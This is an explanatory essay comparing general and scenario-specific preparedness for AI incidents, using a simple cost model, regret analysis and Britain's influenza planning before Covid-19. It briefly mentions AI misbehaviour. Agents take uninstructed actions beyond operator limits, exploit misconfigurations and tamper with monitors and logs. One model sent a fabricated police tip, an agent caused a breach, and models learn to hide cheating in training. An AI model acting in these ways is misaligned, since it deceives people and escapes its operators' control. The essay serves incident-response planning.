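# General-purpose versus scenario-specific preparedness for AI incidents and misuse

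## What it means to prepare in general or for a named scenario

Preparedness for AI incidents is the work that AI developers, companies that use AI and governments do in advance to prevent or limit harm from AI systems. Some of this work builds general capacity, meaning the people, tools, authority and routines that help in many kinds of incident, including unforeseen ones. An example is an on-call engineer with the power to switch a model off. The rest goes into scenario plans, which are safeguards and response steps for one named way that harm could happen, such as a terrorist group getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon. Budgets are finite, so any organisation that prepares ends up with some mix of the two, even if nobody planned it.

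Suppose two AI developers rent out the same AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision), which pays suppliers' invoices for client companies. One night, at both firms, the agent starts sending money to accounts that no client has approved. The first developer has spent its preparedness budget on guarding against biological weapons. It has a classifier (a smaller model that screens conversations) for questions about pathogens, a biologist on call at all hours, and a written procedure for suspending users who set off the classifier. None of this covers payments, and the firm keeps detailed logs only of conversations that the classifier flagged. When a client's bank calls at two in the morning, the employee who answers does not know whether she may suspend a paying customer's agent, and she spends the first hours trying to reach someone senior.

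The second developer didn't foresee this incident either. But it keeps logs of every action its agents take, and it has a duty engineer with standing permission to revoke any agent's access without asking. He cuts the agent off within minutes of the call, and by breakfast he can send each client a list of payments to dispute. The response is crude because nobody at the firm has built a tool to distinguish false invoices from real ones. He has to stop every client's payment agents, and some honest suppliers go unpaid that day.

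The first developer is better prepared, however, if a user seeks help growing a pathogen, because its classifier can block the answer during the conversation. The second developer, which can't train a reliable classifier at short notice, may find the conversation in its logs a week later and close the account, but by then the user has the instructions.

### Incidents, misuse and malfunction

Official definitions of an AI incident are recent and differ slightly. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a working definition of an AI-induced incident as one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Its examples of misuse include a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon and a state running hacking operations through many accounts at once. Its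 examples of malfunction include invented facts, failures in critical infrastructure, and flattery that encourages a user's delusions. It puts attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, in a separate category.

At the same workshop, McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, explained that misuse differs from malfunction in that people intend the harm. He also pointed out that misuse starts to become a security problem once a model has guardrails, because a user who gets an answer that a company's model is not supposed to give has broken through a defence.

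An incident can also be defined without reference to harm. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, reports that the definition does not require anyone to have been hurt. It also excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. The same guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The payments agent would count as a malfunction under the harm-based definition and as a control incident under the agencies' definition, unless a fraudster had planted instructions in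 an invoice. The duty engineer would not know at two in the morning whether that had happened, but his first steps would be the same either way.

A scenario plan, by contrast, requires knowing the cause in some detail, so it starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and with what help from AI. In a threat model for a biological attack, a small group with some laboratory training might use a chatbot to explain the steps at which such a group would normally fail, then order DNA by mail. Safeguards can be added at each step. The chatbot's developer can screen the conversation, and the DNA company can screen the order. If the attackers take another route, they may never encounter those safeguards.

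### Preventing harm and preparing to respond

Both prevention and response can be general or specific to one scenario, though people often assume that prevention is specific and response is general. Giving every agent only the access its task requires is general prevention, and it would have limited the damage from the payments agent even if no one had thought about invoices. A pathogen classifier is prevention for a single scenario. The duty engineer's authority is a general form of response preparation, while a stock of vaccine against one disease is a very specific one.

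The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body of AI developers, defines response as the coordinated process of containing, mitigating and recovering from an identified incident. Interest in response has grown because prevention keeps failing. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) concluded that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention alone to be insufficient, and added societal resilience as a fourth pillar beside risk assessment, safe development and control. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) starts its response framework from the premise that "incidents are inevitable".

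### The incident-response cycle

Security teams handle incidents in stages. The October 2026 guidance from NIST and its partner agencies adapts these stages to AI agents: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

Preparation is what an organisation does before anything goes wrong. Under the guidance, developers should restrict each agent's access, build ways to cut it off quickly, hold drills, and assume that agents will often find and exploit any misconfiguration. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its safety policy to write procedures and run exercises for several scenarios. These included a pause in training when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers agreed safeguards. They also included a security incident involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and severe jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past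 a model's safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy half marks on this point because Anthropic promised future procedures but said little about what staff would do.

Detection has a mixed record. In September 2025 Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example for others to follow. But a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's own models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company. The October guidance calls for monitoring at every layer, from the model's reasoning to the network, and for "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its permitted area. It also tells developers to keep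 agents away from the monitors and the logs.

Once someone has noticed a warning sign, it has to reach a person with the authority to act, a step that emergency planners call escalation. The next step is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading. For an AI system, the options include freezing further training, revoking customers' access and rolling back to an earlier version of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations write down in advance when they would do each. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that disconnecting one computer may achieve little against an agent that can reach many tools and services (reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). Japan AISI worries that responders who cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend the whole system, which is roughly what the second developer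 did to its clients.

Recovery means resuming operation without repeating the failure. According to National Law Review's summary of the October guidance, a developer rebuilds from verified copies, tests the shutdown mechanisms, and replays the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them. Training adds a difficulty that ordinary software does not have. If a model learns during training to cheat on its tasks, penalising only the cheating the developer can see may teach the model to cheat in ways that are harder to see, so the guidance calls for recovery procedures that avoid this.

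The cycle ends with telling others and learning from what happened, though the October guidance calls for developers to notify people throughout. Notification is much slower in practice. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a legal duty to report, the obvious remedy, can substitute for the ability to respond. If a regulator has nobody to send, even a prompt report gives it only information.

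NIST's report on the workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, cautions that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants feared that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react. In that case, software has to take over some of the duty engineer's authority and halt an agent automatically, and someone has to decide beforehand what triggers the halt.

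### All hazards, some hazards, one hazard

Emergency managers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they usually take an all-hazards approach, which means planning once for the functions that many disasters share, then adding what particular disasters need. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide for state and local planners, uses evacuation as its example. Floods, wildfires and chemical releases differ in speed and in the area they affect, but any of them may force a town to order people out and open shelters, and the general tasks are the same each time. The town puts these tasks in a base plan, then adds annexes for particular functions and for particular hazards, such as a pandemic, a dam failure or a cyber incident.

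Even a hazard annex can be more or less specific. A hurricane may travel up the coast, turn inland along a bay, or take a middle track that hits both areas, and planners can write a separate "branch" for each track. FEMA advises writing branches only for important options. It warns against plans so general that they give too little direction, and against plans so long and detailed that responders don't use them.

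The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan is mostly general. CISA wrote in its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, that the plan is not a step-by-step manual, "nor could it be, as every incident and every response is different". The draft assigns the lead roles. CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI pursue the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The draft also includes a severity scale, on which an incident at level three or above can lead the agencies to set up a formal coordination group. CISA did not consider this sufficient, and the draft lists further documents to come, including annexes for particular sectors and "contingency-specific plans".

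AI preparedness can fall anywhere on the same scale. At the general end, logging and shutdown authority help in almost every incident. Plans for a class of events are more specific. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes emergency planning for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, which could have many causes. A plan for a single scenario also specifies how the incident happens. Sometimes the difference between these levels is only in how a plan is worded. The first developer's procedure for suspending a user would also have worked against the payments agent if it had covered any dangerous account or agent.

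### What each kind of preparation can supply

General capacity covers incidents nobody foresaw, and AI may produce many of them. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on how likely different outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced AI fits this description, since expert forecasts of its arrival differ by orders of magnitude and its failures are hard to predict. The paper adds that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to arrive as predicted, and that government capabilities built for one scenario rarely transfer well to another. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) similarly argues that resilience strategies for mobile-phone networks are unlikely to succeed if they are based mainly on a list of foreseen events.

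Planning for a named scenario provides things that people cannot improvise during an incident. An engineer on duty can revoke a password, but cannot produce a trained classifier or a stock of vaccine. An official cannot order a cloud company to shut down a runaway model without a law that grants that power. Classifiers, vaccines and laws take months or years, and no one will start on them until someone has named the danger. Bengio and colleagues concede that it is difficult to prepare for unknown incidents, and much of what they recommend is tied to named threats: biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and deepfakes. Their recommendations include screening DNA orders to guard against biological attacks and repairing vulnerable software faster to guard against cyber attacks.

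General and scenario-specific preparedness differ less than they seem to, because both take time to build. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI crises and judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not field them in time without active preparation. The ratings were somewhat better for biological and cyber scenarios, where existing institutions could supply part of the response. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had identified, each at most twice, so the result is an informed guess. If it is roughly right, a government that does not plan around a particular scenario still has to spend money early on staff, legal powers and exercises, without knowing what they will first be used for. How much of that money should go to a scenario-specific plan instead depends on how likely the scenario is and how much better the plan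 would work than general capacity.

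## When a specific plan is worth more than general capacity

A little arithmetic shows how likelihood and effectiveness combine. The model here is an illustration with round numbers, and nobody has measured the real values for AI. Take everything that an organisation expects to lose from AI incidents over the next few years, and call that total 1. Four quantities then settle the choice between a plan for one scenario and general capacity:

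- *r* is the scenario's share of the total expected loss.
- *f* is the fit, the chance that the scenario, if it happens, takes a form that the plan can handle.
- *s* is the share of the scenario's loss that the plan prevents when it fits.
- *g* is the share of the loss that general capacity prevents in every incident, whatever the cause.

The plan prevents r × f × s of the total, and general capacity prevents g. If they cost the same, the plan is the better purchase when

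r × f × s > g

r is a share of expected loss, not a probability. A biological attack that has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $10 billion in damage adds $100 million to the expected loss. A hundred payment errors that are sure to happen and cost $1 million each add the same amount. If a developer faced only these two sources of loss, r would be 0.5 for the attack, even though the attack will probably never happen.

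Suppose a developer puts r at 0.6 for biological misuse, s at 0.8 and g at 0.2. The plan then prevents 0.48 × f, which is more than 0.2 only if f exceeds about 0.42. So the planners can be wrong about the form of the attack more often than they are right, and the plan can still prevent more than general capacity would. If r is only 0.1, even a plan that fits every time prevents just 0.08, which is less than 0.2. Since f and s can't exceed 1, a plan can prevent more than general capacity at equal cost only if r is larger than g.

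Many organisations can afford some of both. With f at 0.5, general capacity prevents 0.20 of the loss and leaves 0.80. If the plan then acts on the remaining loss, it prevents 0.24 of that 0.80, or 0.192, and the two together prevent 0.392. Adding 0.20 and 0.24 would count some of the prevented loss twice.

The case for a specific plan also gets stronger once the basics are in place. A second round of spending on general capacity will probably achieve less than the first, because the firm already has its logs and its duty engineer. If the second round would stop only a tenth of the remaining loss, a plan with the same f and s prevents more loss once r is above 0.25, compared with the 0.5 needed against the first round.

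### When the planner may be wrong about r

Suppose the developer doesn't know whether r is 0.6 or 0.1, and f is still 0.5. The plan prevents 0.24 if r is 0.6 and 0.04 if r is 0.1, while general capacity prevents 0.20 either way. On average, the plan does better only if the developer is more than 80% sure that r is 0.6. The threshold is this high because the plan prevents only 0.04 more than general capacity if r is 0.6, but 0.16 less if r is 0.1.

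That calculation keeps the total expected loss the same in both cases. If the planner is sure about the other losses and unsure only about the size of the biological one, a high r also means a larger total loss, so the plan can prevent more. The required confidence then drops to 64%, which is still high given how widely expert forecasts of advanced AI disagree.

An average also requires a probability, and decision-makers may not agree on one. They can compare regrets instead. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), defines a strategy's regret in a given future as the gap between its performance and that of the best available strategy in the same future. A rule from the statistician L. J. Savage is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

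| Option | Loss prevented if r = 0.6 | Loss prevented if r = 0.1 | Regret if r = 0.6 | Regret if r = 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario plan | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| General capacity | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Savage's rule favours general capacity here, however confident the planner is. Someone 90% sure that r is high would expect the plan to prevent 0.22 and would choose it on expected value, but the rule still favours general capacity. The rule would favour the plan if f were 0.9, because the largest regret would then be 0.128 for the plan and 0.232 for general capacity. With two options and two possible futures, anyone who follows the rule chooses as if the odds were even, which may be far from what they believe.

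The planner could also split the money. If savings rise in proportion to spending, putting a fifth of the budget into the plan cuts the largest regret from 0.04 to 0.032. But savings often don't rise in proportion. For example, a fifth of the funding for a vaccine programme may produce no vaccine.

Lempert and colleagues list several known flaws in Savage's rule. It can be too sensitive to unlikely events with extreme consequences, and people can manipulate it by misreporting how seriously they take each future. Both problems show up in this example. A colleague who wants the biological plan only has to insist that r might be 0.95. In that future the plan would prevent 0.38, so the largest regret of general capacity rises to 0.18 and the recommendation switches to the biological plan, even if everyone else thinks 0.95 is absurd.

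### Fast harms, and plans that need staff

General capacity doesn't work equally well in every incident, because some harms, such as a user obtaining instructions for growing a pathogen, are over before anyone can respond. Suppose g is zero in the biological scenario and still 0.2 in everything else. If r is 0.6, general capacity prevents only 0.08 of the total loss, and the plan prevents more if it fits more than one time in six. If r is 0.1, general capacity prevents 0.18, which is more than the plan can prevent even if it always fits. The speed of the harm therefore strengthens the case for a plan a great deal when the scenario makes up much of the expected loss, and very little when it doesn't. General prevention is a partial exception, since limits on what every agent can access take effect before the incident starts.

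The model also treats the two purchases as alternatives, but a plan may need general capacity to work. A classifier can flag a conversation at two in the morning, but if the case needs judgement, someone with the authority to suspend the account has to be awake. Suppose the plan is half as effective without such staff. It then prevents 0.12 if bought alone, well below the 0.20 from general capacity, but adds 0.192 if bought after general capacity. A planner who looked only at the second figure might buy the plan first and get only 0.12. FEMA's structure of a base plan with hazard annexes avoids this mistake, because each annex is written to build on an existing base plan.

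### Misusers who change route

Misuse is harder to plan for than malfunction because people who intend harm can change their approach when a safeguard stops them. A user blocked by a pathogen classifier can rephrase the question, try another company's model, or attempt a cyberattack instead.

In the example with r at 0.6 and f at 0.5, the plan prevents 0.24. If more than a sixth of the harm it blocks comes back by another route, it prevents less than 0.20 and is worth less than general capacity. The plan also lowers its own r, because the biological route now accounts for a smaller share of the danger and the undefended routes for a larger one. A developer that bases next year's budget on last year's threat model will miss this change.

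After the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina, *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) used game theory to study a version of this problem. In its model, a defender divides spending between protection from attack and from natural disaster, and an attacker decides how much effort to put into attacking.

Even with a single target, more defence can prompt a determined attacker to try harder. In their worked example, the chance of damage is a/(10 × (a + d + c)), where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending on protection from attack, and c is the target's initial security. If the attacker values the damage at 500 units of effort and c is 1, raising spending from zero to 11.5 roughly doubles the attacker's best effort, from 6.1 to 12.5. The chance of damage falls from 8.6% to 5%, but a defender who assumed constant effort would have expected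 3.3%. The attacker gives up only when spending reaches 49.

When there are several targets, the attacker can also switch between them. In an example from Zhuang and Bier, a target is worth protecting from terrorism when it is the only one. Once there is a second, more attractive target, the defender does better to protect the first from natural disaster and spend its counter-terrorism money on the second. They conclude that protection from terrorism tends to become less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, which makes protection from natural disaster, and all-hazards approaches, relatively more desirable. They therefore suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism.

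The part about all-hazards approaches is an inference, because the 2007 model doesn't let the defender buy all-hazards protection. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) adds that option. When all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender relies on it against both terrorism and natural disaster. As its cost rises, the defender adds whichever specialised protection is more cost-effective. The defender stops buying all-hazards protection once a unit of it costs more than a unit of each specialised protection combined. An adaptive attacker therefore doesn't always make general measures the better choice.

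Zhuang and Bier also say that their doubts are about hardening large numbers of targets, not about overarching measures such as intelligence and border security. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to those measures is probably monitoring that follows suspicious users across topics, which is also general capacity. A plan for one route still makes sense if the other routes are much worse for someone trying to misuse the model. If every other way to get help with a pathogen is slow and unreliable, blocking the easy one prevents real harm even though some people will switch.

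Their model also gives a reason to publicise defences. In one case, an attacker gives up if they can see the defender's spending before acting, but attacks if they can't. A developer could get some of this deterrent effect by announcing that it screens for pathogen questions, without revealing how the classifier works.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for favouring general capacity. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing foreseen dangers, with resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that the evils that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond to something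 else. It also concentrates its response in large organisations, whose uniform answer is likely to be wrong and late. People also cannot learn if they may not try anything without a guarantee against error.

Wildavsky wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond. He proposed covering "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they came.

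*Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, says that anticipation requires planners to know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. These correspond roughly to f, r and s. Resilience requires much less foresight but a large stock of what they called "generalizable resources", such as knowledge, wealth, communication and organisational capacity.

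According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky favoured anticipation only when people can both predict the change well and know what to do about it. If they have only one of the two, he still leaned towards resilience. The break-even formula gives this some support because it multiplies fit by the strength of the remedy (s). With r at 0.6, a plan with a good fit of 0.9 but a weak remedy (s = 0.3) prevents 0.16, and one with a strong remedy (s = 0.8) but a poor fit of 0.3 prevents 0.14. Both are below the 0.20 from general capacity.

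Short believed Wildavsky went too far. Many hazards come to light because scientists are monitoring for them, and governments have to pay for that monitoring in advance. Trial and error also assumes that companies will act on their mistakes even when this hurts them in the short term. Researchers who tested this assumption often found it false. And the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who chose to run the trial. These objections are a problem for a company releasing a new model, since its users and the public bear much of the harm from the mistakes it learns from.

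The most serious objection concerns harms that cannot be undone. Existential risks are those that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is unworkable for them because no one gets the chance to learn from the error. In his view, society has to foresee new kinds of threat and accept the downsides of acting before it has any experience of them. In the model, an irreversible catastrophe can have a large r despite a low probability because the loss is so great. It can also have a g close to zero if general capacity consists of response after the event.

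Wildavsky conceded much of this. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The remaining dispute is over how many dangers belong in that category and how well anyone can identify them beforehand.

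But a harm's irreversibility doesn't make a plan fit it any better. Bostrom's list of ways the world might end includes "something unforeseen", which no scenario plan can cover. His argument is a strong reason to spend on prevention, and some of that prevention is general, such as restricting what any AI system can access. The argument supports a plan for a specific catastrophe only to the extent that people understand how that catastrophe would happen.

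### Robust decision making

Many of the arguments so far depend on numbers that nobody knows. Lempert and his colleagues proposed robust decision making as a way to choose without first agreeing on those numbers. They designed it for deep uncertainty, which they define to include disagreement about how a system works and which outcomes are desirable. Analysts look for a strategy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

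The group first lists the actions it could take, the uncertainties outside its control, how it will measure success, and how these might be connected. A computer combines them into hundreds to millions of scenarios. Someone proposes a strategy, and the computer searches for scenarios in which the strategy has high regret. The group then revises the strategy and tries again. At the end, the group should have a strategy that holds up in most scenarios and a description of those in which it fails.

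The preparedness model is small enough to calculate regret by hand. With s fixed at 0.8, setting r to 0.1 or 0.6, f to 0.2 or 0.9, and g to 0.05 or 0.3 gives eight futures. Putting the whole budget into general capacity has its largest regret, 0.38, when r and f are high and g is low. Putting it all into the plan has its largest regret, 0.28, when r and f are low and g is high. If savings again rise in proportion to spending, an even split never has a regret above 0.19. General capacity looked safe on its own when only r was uncertain, but splitting the budget becomes much more attractive once f and g are uncertain too.

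Lempert and colleagues tested the method on a much harder problem, sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They tried policies fixed in advance, from staying the course to a crash effort on the environment, and found that none was robust. The most promising policy set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted its measures each year to reach them, with a "safety valve" that relaxed the effort if the cost went too high (Popper, Lempert and Bankes 2005, *Shaping the Future*). The team also tested the policy against surprises that colleagues had invented to break with current trends. The study was a demonstration, and they did not offer its results as environmental advice.

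The method depends heavily on which futures analysts include. Lempert and colleagues consider too narrow a range to be the most dangerous mistake, and advise analysts to include doubtful scenarios rather than leave out one that might matter. They acknowledge that no accepted standard exists for judging whether the range is wide enough, so a strategy that passed every test can still fail in an incident nobody imagined. Someone also has to judge whether the futures in which the chosen strategy is known to fail are tolerable.

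Mengesha and colleagues have used robust decision making to build a planning matrix for AI preparedness. In this field, an adaptive strategy might mean buying general capacity now and completing a scenario plan when a warning sign appears, which can be a capability threshold. In the earlier example, with r equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, a planner who could wait to learn r would prevent 0.22 on average, compared with 0.20 from the best choice made without knowing it. The gain disappears if the plan takes longer to build than the warning allows, which could easily happen with a vaccine or a new law.

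## Britain's influenza plan and the Covid-19 pandemic

From 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, British officials rated pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. They had a national strategy for it and had rehearsed it. In terms of r × f × s, they had planned for a scenario with a large r. But Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, and Hallett (2024), who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". That is true, but much of what went wrong would also have gone wrong in an influenza pandemic.

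### How a risk assessment became a plan

Before the pandemic, a Cabinet Office unit called the Civil Contingencies Secretariat kept a classified list of the main threats to the country and published a shorter version as the National Risk Register. The classified list is now called the National Security Risk Assessment. Each government department wrote up the risks it was responsible for and estimated how likely each one was and how much harm it would do. These two estimates determined each risk's rank.

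Hospitals can't work out from a risk's rank how many beds they need to find, so the Secretariat asked departments to write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for every risk. Its guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, required each scenario to be a challenging but plausible version of the risk, grounded in data or precedent. Every risk had to have one so that nobody would compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Planners then prepared for the numbers in the scenario.

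When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a senior official told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any year, based on three in the twentieth century, and that the worst case was 750,000 deaths. A 3% annual chance is about 14% over five years.

The Secretariat left some risks off the list because they were too unlikely to happen within a few years. In 2014 and 2016 it excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019 the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. A coronavirus pandemic was missing for a different reason. Officials grouped similar risks around one representative scenario, and they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. SARS had spread between countries in 2002 and 2003, and MERS had caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015, so a worse coronavirus was surely likelier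 than 1 in 20,000.

Most of the method remains in use, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published with the new register.

| Rule | Before Covid-19 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Likelihood and impact | Likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5 |
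| Scenario | One reasonable worst case per risk | One reasonable worst case per risk |
| Period for judging likelihood | Five years in 2014 and 2016, one to two years for the 2019 cut-off | Five years, or two for malicious risks |
| Likelihood floor | 1 in 20,000, later 1 in 100,000 | No figure in the public guide |
| Scenario at pandemic scale | Influenza | An unknown pathogen, allowing for all five routes of transmission |

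The classified version may still have the floor. Mengesha and colleagues write that the national assessment still has a floor of 1 in 100,000, and object that it excludes the novel risks that are hardest to estimate. They also criticise a two-year horizon, but under the 2026 guide that limit applies only to malicious risks such as cyberattacks. The government has partly addressed the horizon problem by assessing 26 slower-moving risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

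### The 2011 strategy and Exercise Cygnus

The Department of Health published its influenza strategy in November 2011, after a review of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009. Officials planned for a virus that would make half the population ill and, without effective treatment, kill 2.5% of those with symptoms. In a population of 67 million, that would be 837,500 deaths. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks at the peak.

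Officials thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new strain abroad or on arrival in Britain, and didn't believe that local measures would buy much time. Under the plan, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life, advise everyone on hygiene and on staying at home when ill, and rely on voluntary compliance. Officials also believed that they could adapt the plan to other respiratory diseases such as SARS, which they described as being "ready for flu, ready for anything".

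Exercise Cygnus tested these arrangements in October 2016. For three days, more than 950 people from central and devolved government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

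The exercise report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and drew 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand quickly enough. Departments had planned separately, and people relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. The health service also intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which had no spare capacity.

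Because the exercise started in week seven, nobody practised slowing the virus in week one.

### What the coronavirus broke

Officials also had a scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza, based on SARS. In the 2019 version, 200 people died and another 2,000 were harmed, on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. In the same assessment's influenza scenario, 820,000 died. Covid-19 matched neither scenario, because it was a new coronavirus like SARS but spread on the scale of influenza. Planners also failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would pass it on, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Such transmission makes it much harder to control a disease by finding the sick.

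Ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy almost at once. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home, contrary to the strategy's assumption that government could not hold back the spread and its presumption in favour of voluntary compliance. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that the government had devised lockdown as the pandemic unfolded. It had no guidelines for when to impose one and no clear expectation of what one would achieve. The Treasury also had no plan for supporting people who stayed at home for months. National output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, and officials later attributed part of the fall to lockdown.

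### A scenario that was too narrow

Several departments told the inquiry that Covid-19 had been a "black swan", a catastrophe nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because of the earlier SARS and MERS outbreaks. The World Health Organization had also put both diseases on its list of research priorities in 2017, and a year later it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. Hallett accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, but she considered it a mistake to treat it as representative of all the others.

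In 2013 one of the government's own expert committees told the health department that another outbreak like SARS was probable, but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The department still based its scenario on SARS alone, which implied to everyone further down the system that an outbreak of any disease other than influenza would stay small.

Even the small scenario had less planning behind it than the risk assessments suggested. In successive assessments between 2008 and 2019, officials wrote that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry repeatedly asked for this plan but received only interim plans belonging to individual health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

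Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the use of few scenarios. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, so the system used risk assessment to identify capabilities it could adapt quickly. She added that her unit didn't have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Her account of how a representative scenario should work is reasonable, but it requires someone to check that the capabilities would be useful in a different pandemic, and nobody did. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, had recorded unease in 2010 that people would mistake the worst case for a prediction.

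### A plan for coping with deaths

Hancock told the inquiry that planning for influenza was a smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had a motive to blame the doctrine he inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said he "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but were right to have a practical plan in case other measures failed.

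The doctrine came partly from the way officials wrote scenarios. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because they couldn't predict how well these would work against an unknown virus. This convention is sensible for comparing risks, but planners came to treat the deaths in the scenario as inevitable. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but unevenly for prevention. He raised the problem with the Cabinet Office twice more in 2014. The Cabinet Office still followed the convention after the pandemic, and its 2023 register described an "unmitigated" pandemic that kills 2.5% of those who fall ill.

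In the formula, this is a problem with s, not f, so a better choice of scenario would not have fixed it. An influenza pandemic in 2020 would have fitted the plan perfectly. But if the plan could prevent only a tenth of the loss, then with r at 0.6 and f at 1 it would prevent 0.06 of the total, well below the 0.20 from general capacity in the earlier example.

The doctrine was more defensible for influenza than it looks after Covid-19. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next faster than the original coronavirus did, which gives contact tracers less time. But officials applied the same pessimism to every large outbreak, without asking which viruses they might be able to stop.

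### Capacity that exercises had found wanting

Britain also lacked things that would have helped in almost any serious epidemic. Public Health England, the agency responsible for developing tests, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases, according to its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie. It had never planned to do mass testing or mass contact tracing. England's four treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Hospitals ran at full capacity every winter, even without an emergency.

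These problems were known before the pandemic. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that Britain needed laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, and should not expect to repair gaps with "quick fixes" during each new threat. Participants in a SARS exercise that June raised problems with contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes. The same problems kept coming up in exercises for the next 13 years.

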